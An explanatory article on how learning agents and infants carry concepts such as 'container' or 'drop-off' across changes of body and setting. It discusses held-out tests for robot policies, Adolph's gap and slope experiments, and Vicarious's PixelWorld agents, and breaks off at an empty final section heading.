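# How learned agents generalise concepts as their range of interaction and their bodies change

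## What it means for an agent to carry a concept into new situations

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions that affect what it observes next. Infants, robot arms with cameras, and programs that play video games are all agents in this sense. An agent that learns by acting learns in a limited set of situations, with one body and a modest set of actions. Much of what it learns is useful only if it carries over to new situations, because nobody can train a robot on every object in every house.

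A concept, as the word is used here, is knowledge that an agent takes from one context and reuses in others. For example, a robot arm might practise dropping blocks into a red bowl and then be tested with a bucket, a mug, a half-open drawer and the same bowl turned upside down. If it drops blocks into the first three but does not try to fill the upturned bowl, it has learned something like the concept "container". An arm that releases blocks over anything red has learned something else. An agent can show that it has a concept by telling when something holds (this is a container, that is not) or by bringing it about (the block ends up inside). It may have only one of these abilities, as with a program that can mark every bowl in a photograph but has no means of filling one.

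### The vocabulary of acting and learning

Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, a survey of the field, set out the usual notation. At time *t* the world is in some true state *x*ₜ, which covers where the bowl is, how heavy it is and what lies behind it. The agent has no direct access to that state. It gets an observation *o*ₜ, such as a camera image or a set of joint angles, and it chooses an action *a*ₜ. The actions open to it make up its action space: joint and gripper commands for the arm, key presses for a game player. Everything the agent has observed and done so far is its history *h*ₜ. A policy is the learned rule that turns the history into actions, and the survey writes it as

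π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *c*),

the probability of each action given the history and a context *c*. The context may be a written instruction, a picture of the goal or a description of the body that the policy has to control.

There are two main ways to train a policy. In imitation learning, training adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to the actions a demonstrator chose. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries different actions, and training shifts the policy towards those that earn more reward. A reinforcement learning agent partly determines its own training data, because what it observes depends on what it does. For example, a robot arm that never tips a bowl gets no data on how objects fall out when a bowl is tipped.

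Embodiment means the agent's body as it matters for control: its shape, joints, sensors and permitted actions. Changing the body can change the outcome a great deal even when the policy stays fixed. *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents* (Pfeifer and Scheier, 1998) describes small wheeled robots called Didabots that follow a single rule, turning away from whichever side a sensor detects an obstacle on. When its sensors are on its sides, a Didabot doesn't detect a foam cube straight ahead, so it pushes the cube along until a second cube at its side makes it turn away. After about 20 minutes, the robots have gathered most of the cubes into a few clusters. When the sensors are at the front, robots running the same network mostly avoid the cubes. Nothing in the network corresponds to a concept of tidying, though an observer might credit the robots with side sensors with having one.

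A skill is a learned stretch of behaviour that reliably produces a certain result, such as grasping or pushing. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it further on robot data. An agent's interaction range is the set of objects, scenes, tasks, actions and bodies through which it has acted or can act on the world. The arm with the red bowl has a very small interaction range.

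### Detecting a container and knowing how to handle one

An instruction such as "put the block in the container" reaches a robot as a string of symbols, and something has to connect the symbol "container" to actual containers. The symbol grounding problem is the problem of how symbols can get their meaning from something other than more symbols. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compared it to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to further entries. Someone who already speaks another language might work out the meanings, as decipherers of ancient scripts have done, but a person with no first language could look up entries for ever without learning what any of them means.

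Harnad's proposed solution starts from the senses. He separates discrimination, which is judging whether and how much two inputs differ, from identification, which is giving every member of a class the same name. An agent can discriminate between inputs just by comparing sensory copies of them, but to identify an input it needs a detector that keeps only the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from the non-members they could be confused with. Some detectors may be innate, but an agent has to learn most of them. The names of detected categories then serve as elementary symbols that can be combined into longer descriptions. For example, if "container" and "handle" are both grounded, "a bucket is a container with a handle" is grounded too.

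On this detection view of concepts, whether a feature is good enough to identify a container depends on what else the agent could mistake for one. In a laboratory that holds only bowls and flat plates, a curved rim is a reliable feature. It stops being reliable once the agent meets hoops and upturned bowls. The detector has not changed, but it now has to sort a wider range of objects than the one in which it formed. A cue like the rim, which predicts the right answer in training but is not what the concept is about, is called a shortcut.

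O'Regan and Noë (2001) take a different view in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*. They argue that seeing is a way of exploring the world, and that it rests on knowing how sensory input changes when one moves. They call the rules that govern these changes sensorimotor contingencies. Their example, taken from the neuroscientist Donald MacKay, is a container. A blind person holding a bottle receives very little sensation from it at any instant, yet has the feeling of holding a bottle, because the brain is ready for how the sensation would change if the hand moved. If the hand slid up, the bottle would narrow towards the neck; if it slid down, smooth glass would give way to a paper label. A pitcher differs from a bottle in that a person can turn it to hide the handle behind its body. This knowledge is practical. People cannot list the distortions a curved surface undergoes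 as they move past it, but they notice at once when new glasses change those distortions.

O'Regan and Noë were explaining visual experience, so applying their account to concepts in general goes beyond its original purpose. Doing so gives a mastery view, on which having the concept "container" means knowing what will happen when one tips, fills, covers or reaches into things. Some designers of simulated agents have gone further and treated an agent's behaviours themselves as its concepts.

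The two views lead to different predictions when the agent's actions change. Suppose an engineer replaces the arm's gripper with a suction cup and leaves the camera where it was. On the detection view, the concept should be unaffected because the images are the same. The arm should sort bowls from plates as well as before, and only its policy for filling them needs more training. On the mastery view, part of the concept is lost because the arm can no longer predict what its own movements do to a bowl. Its sorting might also get worse if it had been sorting objects by what it could do with them. A fair test would change the actions, keep the sensors the same, and measure how well the arm sorts before any retraining.

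On the mastery view, some of what an agent has learned should survive a change of body. O'Regan and Noë distinguish contingencies that come from the sensory apparatus from those that come from the objects. When an eye moves along a straight line, the pattern of stimulation stays the same, and it would do so even if someone had scrambled the optic nerve. Facts of that kind ought to carry over to a new body. The agent has to work out others afresh, like the engineers O'Regan and Noë imagine steering an underwater vessel after a sea monster has mixed up its cables. The engineers can work out what controls what by pressing levers and watching which dials respond. People do something similar when they wear goggles that turn the visual image upside down. They are helpless at first, can move around after a few days, and find the new view normal after about two weeks. This recovery fits the mastery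 view well, but it does not rule out detection, because a detector with an adjustable correction in front of it would recover too.

### How acting produces better data

Learning by handling may have a practical advantage over learning from pictures. Pfeifer and Scheier recount an experiment by the roboticist Stefano Nolfi with a robot about five centimetres across that had to tell small cylinders from walls. Nolfi first recorded readings from its six infrared sensors at 180 orientations and 20 distances from each kind of object, and trained neural networks on them. The simplest networks classified 22 per cent of the readings correctly, and networks with an extra layer of units classified 35 per cent. Guessing between the two answers would be right half the time, so the count presumably treated undecided outputs as errors. Some failures were unavoidable because the robot had no sensors at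 its back, but the networks also failed at some positions very close to the object.

Nolfi then let the robot move. He started with 100 random networks, rewarded those that kept the robot near a cylinder, and copied the best with small mutations for 100 generations. The successful robots never stopped in front of a cylinder but kept rocking back and forth and slightly from side to side, which held the object within a narrow range of angles and distances. These results can't be compared directly with the earlier percentages, because the robots were rewarded for staying close rather than for naming the object. Still, robots that could move did solve a task that the networks had failed to solve from still readings.

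Pfeifer and Scheier measured how a robot's movement affects its sensor data. Their robot had to collect small cylinders and leave large ones, and its built-in reflexes made it circle whatever it met. Its readings varied along four independent dimensions when taken from random fixed positions, but along only one when taken while circling. The robot turned faster around small cylinders, so its rate of turning was enough to tell the two sizes apart. The category had become easy to learn because the robot's own motion had removed most of the irrelevant variation. However, the designers had supplied the circling, so the robot did not have to discover that circling was useful.

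Something similar may hold for children. Thill and Twomey (2016), in *What's on the Inside Counts*, recorded the month by which at least half of 1,142 infants said each word on a standard list of early words. How often mothers used a word, how easily it calls up an image and how pleasant it is together explained 38 per cent of the variation in that age. Adding adults' ratings of how easily one can physically interact with what the word refers to (high for "doll", low for "first") improved the prediction. Infants tended to say the higher-rated words earlier. This is a correlation over 151 words, so it cannot show that physical interaction causes the learning.

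A robot that tells small cylinders from large ones by how fast it turns learns the distinction easily, but its concept depends partly on its own wheels and sensors. In a thought experiment, Pfeifer and Scheier move all the infrared sensors to one side and leave the network unchanged. They predict that the robot will no longer be able to sort the cylinders. They did not report running the experiment, but the Didabots give good reason to believe their prediction.

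### Ways in which the range can widen

A situation can be new in several ways, and an agent may cope with one but fail at another. Researchers measure how well an agent handles each with a held-out test, which uses cases they deliberately left out of training.

| What is new | Example with containers | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | A bucket, after training on bowls | Keep some objects out of training and use them in the familiar scene |
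| Combinations of known parts | A ring into a mug, after training on rings into bowls and blocks into mugs | Leave out chosen pairs while every part still appears in training |
| Scenes | The same bowl in a kitchen | Test in rooms absent from training, with the same body |
| Tasks | Emptying a bowl, after training only on filling | Leave out whole goals or instructions |
| Actions | Pushing a bowl, when the arm could only grasp before | Change the action space and test before and after retraining |
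| Bodies | A five-fingered hand in place of a gripper | Leave one type of body out of training |

The rows overlap in practice, since a new kitchen brings new objects with it. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that learn from video, uses broader categories. Its change of scene can include new objects, layout and lighting, as long as the body stays the same. Its change of embodiment can include new sensors, a different rate of issuing commands, or a change in what a given command physically does.

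Interpreting a held-out score also requires the familiar score. A robot that fills a new bucket in 60 of 100 attempts has carried over almost everything if it managed 62 with the old bowl, but has lost a good deal if it managed 98.

### The robot in the kitchen

An example from Wu and colleagues shows how much the choice of what to hold out matters. The training data include a human hand moving a block to a target in a laboratory and in a kitchen, but a robot doing so only in the laboratory. The test puts the robot in the kitchen.

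| | Laboratory | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Human hand | training | training |
| Robot | training | test |

Here the training data include both the robot and the kitchen, but never together. The policy can succeed by combining what it learned about kitchens from the human footage with what it learned about moving the arm from the laboratory data. Suppose the target is a bowl beside the sink. The policy has to find the bowl among taps and dishes, which appear in training only with a human hand in the picture, and then issue joint commands that it has learned only against a laboratory background.

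This can go wrong in several ways. The network may have formed separate internal codes for footage with hands and footage with robots, in which case what it learned about kitchens from the hand footage won't transfer to the robot. It may also imitate the hand too closely. The same action may need different joints and timing on a robot, as Wu and colleagues point out, and movements that look alike can make contact in different ways. They therefore suggest training such systems to match outcomes, such as where the block ends up, rather than movements.

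Success can also mislead, because the kitchen counter may have looked so much like the laboratory bench that the robot data alone would have been enough. Training a second policy without the footage of hands in the kitchen and running it in the same place would test this. If the second policy does equally well, the human footage contributed nothing to the result, and the original test showed only that the robot can cope with a slightly different room.

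Researchers would call a success in the kitchen "zero-shot", meaning that the system had no training on the case being tested. They would use the same word if the kitchen appeared in no training footage, or if the robot were of a type absent from the data, although these are much harder tests. Wu and colleagues cite V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model (a model that predicts what an agent will observe after an action) that robots can use for planning. It works in new scenes without any data from them, but on a type of robot that appeared in its later training, so this result is good evidence that it can handle new scenes but no evidence that it can handle new bodies.

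With large models, researchers also have to specify which training data a test case was held out from. A kitchen may be missing from the robot data but still resemble thousands of kitchens in the internet video the model was trained on first. Wu and colleagues note that such overlap is hard to detect in web-scale data. They ask researchers to report whether a system had no training in the target setting, a brief calibration there or full fine-tuning, and how much target data it used.

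## Infants who learn about drops while sitting and again while crawling

Babies who have just begun to crawl will go over the edge of a bed if nobody stops them, but they become more careful over the following weeks. Psychologists often study this change with the visual cliff, a table with a sheet of safety glass over what looks like a sheer drop, so that infants can crawl past the edge without falling. Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk made it famous in 1960. Infants are sensitive to depth months before they crawl, so depth perception alone can't explain why they start to avoid the drop. Crawling itself seems to matter. In a 1984 experiment on infants about eight months old, 35 per cent of those who had been crawling for 11 days avoided the glass, compared with 65 per cent of those who had been crawling for 41 days.

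*Specificity of Learning* (Adolph, 2000) reviewed three proposals about what crawling teaches infants. Near-falls and parents' sudden grabs might teach them to fear heights. The view over an edge might disturb infants who are used to having the floor close to their faces. Or infants might learn that a body needs a solid surface under it. All three describe general knowledge about drops, which should protect an infant in any posture. Adolph tested this by placing the same infants at the edge of a gap in two postures, one familiar and one fairly new.

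### The adjustable gap

Infants usually sit well for many weeks before they crawl well. Adolph tested 19 nine-month-olds who had been sitting for 104 days and crawling for 45 days on average. The apparatus had two platforms separated by a gap 76 cm deep, with no glass over it. In the sitting condition, the infant leaned out towards a toy on a stick, which an assistant held 0 to 90 cm from the edge. In the crawling condition, the toy lay on the far platform, which the assistant moved to make the gap 0 to 90 cm wide. A parent coaxed the infant from the far side, and an experimenter stayed close but gave support only once the infant began to fall.

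A gap that is easy for one infant may be impossible for another, so Adolph first estimated each infant's limit in each posture. After a success, the experimenter widened the gap by 6 cm. After a fall or a refusal, she repeated the same gap, gave the infant an easy one to keep up interest, and then narrowed the original gap by 4 cm. The infant's boundary was the largest gap it managed on at least two thirds of trials. Adolph then added trials at 6 cm below the boundary, at 6, 12 and 18 cm above it, and at 90 cm. A gap 12 cm above the boundary was therefore roughly as dangerous for one infant as for another, in both postures.

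| | Sitting | Crawling |
|---|---|---|
| Average boundary | 26.6 cm | 10.1 cm |
| Range of boundaries | 20–32 cm | 2–18 cm |
| Probability of falling at the boundary | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Probability of falling 12 cm above it | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Share of risky-gap trials on which infants fell | 19% | 61% |

When sitting, the infants refused gaps about as often as the danger warranted. When crawling, six of the 19 attempted every gap, even the 90-cm one, which meant crawling over the edge into empty space. The other 13 took some account of the gap's size but still attempted many gaps where they were certain to fall.

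An infant who refused all wide gaps and accepted all narrow ones in both postures would also have fallen more often while crawling, because the widest gap it could manage was narrower in that posture. Adolph therefore compared the two postures at equal gap widths. The 13 more careful infants refused gaps of 14 to 32 cm more often while crawling than while sitting. They evidently had some sense that they could manage less while crawling, but they did not lower their estimate nearly enough.

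They did not learn much from falling either. After an infant fell, the experimenter presented the same gap again, and the infant tried to cross it on 88 per cent of these repeats. Most infants fussed slightly when they fell, so they probably disliked it. Trust that the experimenter would catch them does not easily explain their recklessness, because they were less reckless while sitting. They stretched an arm out over the gap and drew it back equally often in both postures, which suggests that they were gathering information about their balance but could use it well only while sitting.

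In the first experiment, the far platform was always 90 cm away in the sitting condition, which might have made the infants more cautious. Adolph repeated the experiment with 17 other infants and moved the platform in both conditions. The results were the same. Eight of these infants fell into the 90-cm gap while crawling but not while sitting.

### From crawling to walking

In a study published in 1997, Adolph had already found a similar failure to transfer learning from crawling to walking. She followed infants for months on a walkway that could tilt from flat to 36 degrees. New crawlers plunged headfirst down slopes far too steep for them. By their last weeks of crawling, the same infants crawled down safe slopes and slid down or avoided risky ones. Once they began to walk, they tried to walk down the slopes they had recently refused to crawl down. Adolph found no transfer even when she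 tested them in both postures on consecutive trials at the same risky slope. Their judgement improved over weeks of walking, but no faster than it had while they were crawling.

Kretch and Adolph (2012), in *Cliff or Step?*, tested whether the same would happen at a sheer edge. They used a drop-off without glass, adjustable from 0 to 90 cm, and compared 12-month-old experienced crawlers, 12-month-old new walkers and 18-month-old experienced walkers. Both experienced groups went over safe drops and refused risky ones. The new walkers stepped over the edge of the 90-cm drop, which is greater than the height of an infant that age, on half their trials. None of the experienced crawlers tried to crawl over it.

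The crawlers and the new walkers were the same age, so age cannot explain the difference between them. But they were different infants, and those who walk early may be bolder to begin with. The slope study is better evidence on this point because it followed the same infants from one posture to the next.

Encouragement might also explain the falls, since the adults in Kretch and Adolph's study beckoned and offered toys and snacks. In *Decisions at the Brink*, Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016) tested 30 infants of the same three kinds and asked their mothers to encourage them on some trials and discourage them on others. The new walkers again fell while trying to walk over impossibly high drops, and they followed their mothers' advice inconsistently. The paper also describes an earlier study with a 50-degree slope. New walkers in that study went over the brink on 75 per cent of trials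 when their mothers encouraged them and on more than half when their mothers told them not to, so encouragement made them bolder but was not the main reason they fell.

### Affordances and balance

Adolph and her collaborators explain these results using affordances, which are possibilities for action that depend on both the body and its surroundings. For example, the highest drop that 12-month-old crawlers can manage ranges from 6 to 23 cm, so only some of them can crawl down a 15-cm step. Adolph, Kretch and LoBue (2014), in *Fear of Heights in Infants?*, argue that infants stop at a large drop because they perceive that they cannot get down it by crawling or walking. On this account, infants learn to judge what their bodies can do at the moment, rather than a general fact about heights.

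Adolph's sway model explains why infants would have to learn about drops separately in each posture. To stay balanced, an infant has to keep its body within the range from which its muscles can pull it back, and this range is different in each posture. A sitting infant pivots at the hips, a crawling infant at the wrists and a walking infant at the ankles. Each posture also uses different muscles and gives a different view of the ground. An infant who knows how far it can lean when sitting therefore still has to learn how far it can lean when crawling.

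Learning generalises widely within a posture, though. The infants in the gap experiments had learned to keep their balance on ordinary floors, and while sitting they immediately applied this to a gap they had never encountered. In the slope study, control infants without repeated practice on the laboratory slopes behaved much like those who had it, and none of the infants had experience of slopes outside the laboratory.

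Infants also cope with changes in their own bodies. They grow and gain skill so quickly that a slope can be risky one week and safe the next, yet their judgements in a given posture kept improving. Memorised facts about particular slopes would soon have been out of date. Experimenters have produced a similar change by putting 18-month-old walkers in slippery Teflon-soled shoes. The infants then treated slopes of 15 degrees or less as uncertain and looked to their mothers for advice, although in ordinary shoes they had walked down safe slopes whatever their mothers said.

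This is close to the view that having a concept means knowing how to handle things, though infants seem to learn to handle them one posture at a time.

### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

The infants in these studies all moved themselves about, so the results don't show whether they could have learned as much by just watching their surroundings move past. Richard Held and Alan Hein tested this in 1963 with kittens they had reared in the dark. For three hours a day they put pairs of kittens into a lighted carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements pulled the other round through a mechanical linkage, so both received equivalent visual stimulation. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on the visual cliff. The kittens that had walked distinguished the shallow side from the deep side, but those that had ridden showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that animals need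 to move themselves to develop visual control of their behaviour.

In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether the passive kittens had become reluctant to move in response to what they saw. They exposed one eye of each kitten to light while the kitten moved itself, and the other eye while the kitten was riding. The kittens succeeded on the visual cliff when they could use only the first eye and failed when they could use only the second. A general reluctance to move would have affected performance with both eyes equally.

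Other researchers had trouble replicating the carousel result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that passive kittens fail because they have little reason to pay attention. They let some passive kittens watch toy cars race round a track. Others could drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups later distinguished depth on the visual cliff, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not. The go-cart kittens controlled their own movement in a sense, so the kittens that watched toy cars are stronger evidence against Held and Hein. The experiment with separate eyes doesn't rule out inattention as the explanation, because a kitten may also pay less attention while riding.

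Held's experiments on human adults met a similar objection. People wearing prisms that shifted their view learned to correct for the shift when they walked about, but not when someone pushed them in a wheelchair. They also failed to correct for it when they moved the wheelchair themselves, which suggests that the kind of movement mattered. Several later experiments found that people can adapt without moving themselves. By the late 1970s, most researchers thought that self-produced movement helps such learning but is not essential.

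### Fear of heights and changes in what infants see

Campos, Bertenthal and Kermoian (1992), in *Early Experience and Emotional Development*, argued that moving about makes infants wary of heights. They found that locomotor experience accounted for wariness when they held age constant, and that infants who had used wheeled baby walkers were wary too. They also followed an infant with an orthopaedic disability, who showed no wariness while he had no experience of moving about. Other studies found that crawling infants' hearts sped up when an experimenter lowered them over the deep side of the visual cliff, but the hearts of infants who had not begun to crawl did not.

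These results are good evidence that locomotion changes how infants respond to drops, but they fit badly with Adolph's gap experiment, in which the same infants faced the same 76-cm drop while sitting and while crawling and were careful in only one posture. Fear could still be part of the explanation if infants fear a drop only once they recognise that it endangers them in their current posture, but that posture-specific judgement would then explain most of the behaviour, and fear would add little.

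A further experiment by Kretch and Adolph separated the chance of falling from the height of the drop. They asked 14-month-olds to walk across bridges of different widths, as Jarrett (2013) reported for the British Psychological Society. The infants were wary of narrow bridges, but the height of the drop beneath made no difference. Experienced walkers at the adjustable drop-off also often found another way down, such as backing or scooting, which suggests that the drop did not frighten them. LoBue and Adolph (2019), in *Fear in Infancy*, reviewed the evidence and rejected the traditional view that heights are among infants' earliest fears. An adult-like fear of heights could still develop later in childhood.

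A more specific proposal links wariness of drops to how infants sense their own motion. As infants move, the scene streams past at the edges of their vision, and they learn to use this flow to sense that they are moving, an ability called visual proprioception. At the edge of a drop, the nearest visible surfaces are suddenly much farther away, so the flow no longer matches what the infant expects, and the mismatch may cause wariness. Infants can apparently acquire this sensitivity to flow without crawling. According to *Do Balance Demands Induce Shifts in Visual Proprioception in Crawling Infants?* (2019), infants who have used wheeled walkers or powered devices respond to moving side walls in much the same way as crawlers do. These devices hold the infant up, so practice at balancing can't fully explain the sensitivity.

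This proposal fits the go-cart and baby-walker results better than the sway model does, but it fits the gap experiment less well. If crawling changes how an edge looks, infants should be at least as careful while crawling as while sitting, but they were much less careful. The proposal's defenders could reply that each posture produces its own pattern of flow, which infants have to learn separately. The sway model already counts different patterns of flow as one reason learning is posture-specific, so that reply would make the two accounts hard to tell apart.

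### Evidence that some learning carries over

The most direct challenge to posture-specific learning comes from studies in which new walkers avoid drops. In 2005 David Witherington and colleagues reported that new walkers avoided the deep side of the visual cliff more consistently than experienced crawlers of the same age. The glass over the deep side makes this result difficult to interpret. The researchers counted a crossing only when an infant had all four limbs on the deep side, so an infant who leaned out and then retreated counted as avoiding the drop, even though the infant might have fallen without the glass.

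In *The Effect of Specific Locomotor Experiences on Infants' Avoidance Behaviour*, a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues (2020) tested infants without the glass. The 58 crawlers and 44 walkers wore harnesses with slack ropes, which stopped any fall within 5 cm. Each infant had one trial at a 75-cm drop and one at a tub of water level with the platform. At the drop, 31 per cent of the crawlers and 36 per cent of the walkers fell. The walkers who fell and those who did not had both been walking for an average of 1.86 months, whereas those who fell would be expected to have less walking experience if walking infants had to learn about drops from walking. Walkers with more crawling experience were more likely to avoid the drop.

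Age alone predicted avoidance of the drop slightly better than crawling experience did. In a model that included both, each extra month of crawling multiplied the odds of avoiding a fall by 1.46, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 2.42, so the data are also consistent with crawling having no effect. The model classified 73 per cent of the walkers correctly, compared with 64 per cent for guessing that every walker would avoid the drop. At the water, crawling experience alone was a poor predictor, and the best predictor was the time since the infant first moved about by any means.

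In a stronger test, *Experienced crawlers avoid real and water drop-offs, even when they are walking* (Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues, 2021) followed 25 infants over time. They were tested as experienced crawlers, then after an average of about three weeks of walking, and again after nearly five months. The infants avoided both the drop and the water as crawlers, and their behaviour was no different when they were new walkers. This contradicts the slope study, which also tracked infants over time but found that new walkers had to start learning again. However, with 25 infants, the 2021 study could have missed a moderate decline in avoidance among new walkers.

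Burnay and her co-authors suggest that crawling teaches infants to recognise a drop-off, and that new walkers then only need to adjust for their new way of moving. If so, infants with a lot of crawling experience should learn faster once they walk, but Adolph found no such benefit on slopes.

Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. In the harness studies, infants met each edge once per session and had up to two and a half minutes to explore, sit down or change posture. In the experiment by Karasik and her co-authors, infants had many trials of at most 30 seconds each. A new walker with time to sit down can return to a familiar posture. In the 2020 preprint, 12 of the 28 walkers who avoided falling from the real drop got down from the platform safely. The harness studies also used a single height of 75 cm, so they could show that new walkers avoid a large drop, but not whether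 those infants can tell a step they can manage from one that is slightly too high.

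## A simulated agent whose concepts are its own behaviours

According to Adolph, what an infant knows about drops is part of knowing how to crawl or walk. At the AI company Vicarious, Hay, Stark and colleagues (2018) built simulated agents in which such knowledge and skill are inseparable, because each of an agent's concepts is a behaviour it has learned. The main example in their paper, *Behavior Is Everything*, is containment.

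The agents act in PixelWorld, a collection of simulated scenes on a grid of 20 by 37 pixels. The agent is a single pixel. The scenes also contain lines, blobs, containers and closed boxes, each a few pixels in size. These objects follow simple physics, so solid ones collide and the agent can push some of them. The agent perceives only the colours of the nine pixels in the 3×3 block centred on itself, and it has no map or coordinates. It can move up, down, left or right, or give one of two signals, which amount to "yes" and "no".

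With such a small view, an agent standing in a container may see a corner or a stretch of floor, but never the whole container. It has to move around even to find out whether a scene holds one object or two. Hay and colleagues limited the view to isolate what acting contributes without help from a good visual system, though they concede that this might look like needless sensory deprivation.

PixelWorld has 96 sets of scenes. To make a set, the researchers write a few generators in formal logic, each describing a type of scene, and a filter that picks out the scenes where the concept holds. For example, one set is about whether the agent has one object to its right or two. One of its generators places a single small blob on the floor to the agent's right, and the other places two that don't touch. A program then fills in the remaining details at random.

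### Testing a concept and making it hold

The agent uses a testing behaviour to find out whether a concept holds. It explores and then signals "yes" or "no", which ends the attempt. It earns +1 for a correct signal, −1 for a wrong one and nothing for any other action. Nobody shows it which movements to make, so it has to discover movements that reveal the answer.

A changing behaviour makes the concept true, for example by getting the agent into a container. The agent earns +1 only if it signals "yes" while the concept is true, so the behaviour includes some testing to recognise when it has succeeded. The agent also gets some reward for bringing the concept about, which speeds up learning.

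Each behaviour is a policy, a small neural network with some memory of what it has observed. The researchers trained these policies by reinforcement learning. Vicarious' *From Action to Abstraction* (2018), a plainer account of the same work, describes mastery of containment more broadly, to include putting things into containers, taking them out and anticipating what will happen. But the training did not reward prediction, and in the containment tasks the thing to be contained was the agent itself.

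### How one behaviour uses another

Once an agent has learned a simple behaviour, such as testing whether it is in a right-hand corner, it can use that behaviour while learning something harder. This works in four steps:

1. The new policy can choose any of the six basic actions or any earlier behaviour. Suppose it chooses the right-corner test.
2. The right-corner test takes control and chooses moves until it signals.
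3. The environment records the signal in a list, which has one entry for the latest result of each earlier behaviour.
4. The new policy takes control again and receives the list along with its nine pixels.

The behaviour thus serves as an action in the second step and as an observation in the fourth. Without the list, the agent would carry out the test but not keep the result. An entry stays the same when the agent moves elsewhere, so it can go out of date, and the policy also has to learn when to test again. Earlier behaviours can call still earlier ones, much as one computer program calls another.

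One agent learned to tell whether it was inside a container or inside something similar, such as a container with a hole. It uses three earlier behaviours. One moves it down until it rests on a surface, and the other two test for a right and a left corner. If both tests are positive, it signals that it is contained.

In a harder task, the agent starts on the floor between an intact container and one with a hole, and has to get into the intact one. Vicarious published a trace of one attempt in which the intact container was on the left. The agent first called a behaviour for climbing into a possible container on its right, which took about a dozen steps. It then ran the right-corner test, which confirms a container in the simpler task, and got a negative result because of the hole. It climbed out, went to the object on the left, climbed in and signalled success. In all, the agent used seven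 of the 26 earlier behaviours available to it.

### What reuse added

Hay and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. The first, a flat policy, learned each concept directly, using only the six basic actions. The other two learned through a curriculum, a series of simpler tasks that prepare for a harder one. The second kind had a curriculum that the researchers had designed by hand for each concept. The third had a shared curriculum of 11 to 15 simpler behaviours for a whole family of concepts, and had to learn which of those behaviours were useful.

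| | Flat policy | Hand-made curriculum | Shared curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, average over concepts | 74.5% | 84.9% | 80.2% |
| Testing for two objects to the right or one | 52.6% | 90.4% | 89.0% |
| Making concepts hold, average | 52.7% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Getting into the intact container of two | 48.4% | 82.0% | 71.2% |

On the two individual tasks in the table, the flat policy did about as well as a simple rule would. Half the scenes in the counting task had two objects, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The flat policy did not look for a second object behind the first. The agent with the hand-made curriculum climbed over the first object to check, although it sometimes got stuck in a hollow on the way. In the container task, the flat policy stopped searching even when the object on its right was the wrong one. The intact container is equally likely to be on either side,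 so always choosing the right-hand object would also succeed about half the time.

The researchers then removed the basic moves from the agents with curricula, so that these agents could move only by calling earlier behaviours. With the hand-made curriculum, the average fell from 84.9 to 82.7 per cent for testing and from 74.5 to 71.6 per cent for making concepts hold. With the shared curriculum, the averages barely changed. The agents were evidently using the earlier behaviours, and could do almost as well without the basic moves.

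### Concepts that favour acting and concepts that favour seeing

Hay and colleagues also trained a network that saw the whole scene as a single image but could not act. It averaged 79.9 per cent on the testing tasks, better than the flat policy and about level with the shared curriculum, but there were large differences between concepts. The agents with curricula clearly beat the network at telling containers from lookalikes. When the task was to distinguish containers from other kinds of object, or one arrangement of objects from another, the network did better on some concepts and worse on others. These distinctions are easier to see in a picture of the whole scene than with a 3×3 view, which requires the agent to walk around.

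Acting had an especially large advantage in tests of whether an object can be pushed. A still picture presumably gives little evidence of that. Even an agent that pushes an object may not be able to tell whether it moved, because the agent's view moves too. On a plain floor, the agent sees the object beside it whether both of them move or neither does. It therefore has to push the object near a second one, the landmark, and watch whether the distance between the two objects changes. The researchers' curriculum for this concept had 11 tasks on six levels, including finding the landmark and moving next to it.

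Containment is different because a picture of the whole scene does show the hole. The passive network had the information it needed but failed to learn the distinction reliably. It was small and had only 50 training scenes for each concept. The agents also had 50 scenes per concept, but they could make many attempts in them, and those with curricula had practised on other scenes beforehand. The result suggests that checking corners is an easy way to learn about containers from few examples. It doesn't show that vision is unsuited to the concept, and a larger network trained on more pictures might well match the agents.

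### How much the scores prove

Each behaviour went through 200 rounds of training. The agents with curricula could call 11 to 15 earlier behaviours, so each depended on at least 12 times as many rounds as a flat policy. Hay and colleagues reply that their method is meant to make this extra experience reusable. That is a reasonable answer if the aim is to build a better agent, but it doesn't show whether the gain comes from being able to call earlier behaviours or just from more practice. One could separate these explanations by giving a single network the same amount of training on the same simpler tasks and then training it on the harder one.

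The scores are also somewhat higher than a typical training run would give, because the researchers trained each agent five times from different random starting points and reported the best result on the test scenes. Each concept had only 50 test scenes, so one scene changes a score by two percentage points, and choosing the best of five runs could raise it noticeably. For the hand-made curriculum, they also tried up to three curricula per concept and reported the best, which gave it more chances than the other methods. Those extra chances may account for part of its lead over the shared curriculum in testing. Choosing the best run is less likely to explain the rise of more than 20 points in making concepts hold, since the flat policy and the shared curriculum both had five attempts.

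People also did much of the conceptual work by deciding which steps were worth learning. For example, one of the simpler tasks was to climb into a possible container from the floor on its left, which is nearly a step of the finished solution. The agent still had to learn how to carry out the steps and in what order to use them. Hay and colleagues list the need to build so many training tasks as a limitation, and suggest that an agent might one day choose some of them out of curiosity.

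The test scenes were new, but they came from the same generators as the training scenes. Good scores therefore show that the agents could handle new arrangements of familiar kinds of object. The agents also reused the right-corner test in harder tasks than the one it was trained on, but they were trained on each of those tasks too, so none of the results are zero-shot. The researchers did not hold out a type of container, change the size of the agent's view or give it a new way of moving.

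An informative test would be to remove the "up" action and leave the agent's 3×3 view unchanged. An agent already inside a container could still check both corners and correctly report that it was contained. It could no longer climb into a container, and it would probably lose the ability to tell two objects from one, because it does that by climbing over the first. The mastery view predicts such losses when an agent's actions change but its senses don't. In PixelWorld, though, they are almost inevitable because the agent sees so little at once. An agent that could see the whole scene might count the objects without moving.

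### Later work on skills and concepts

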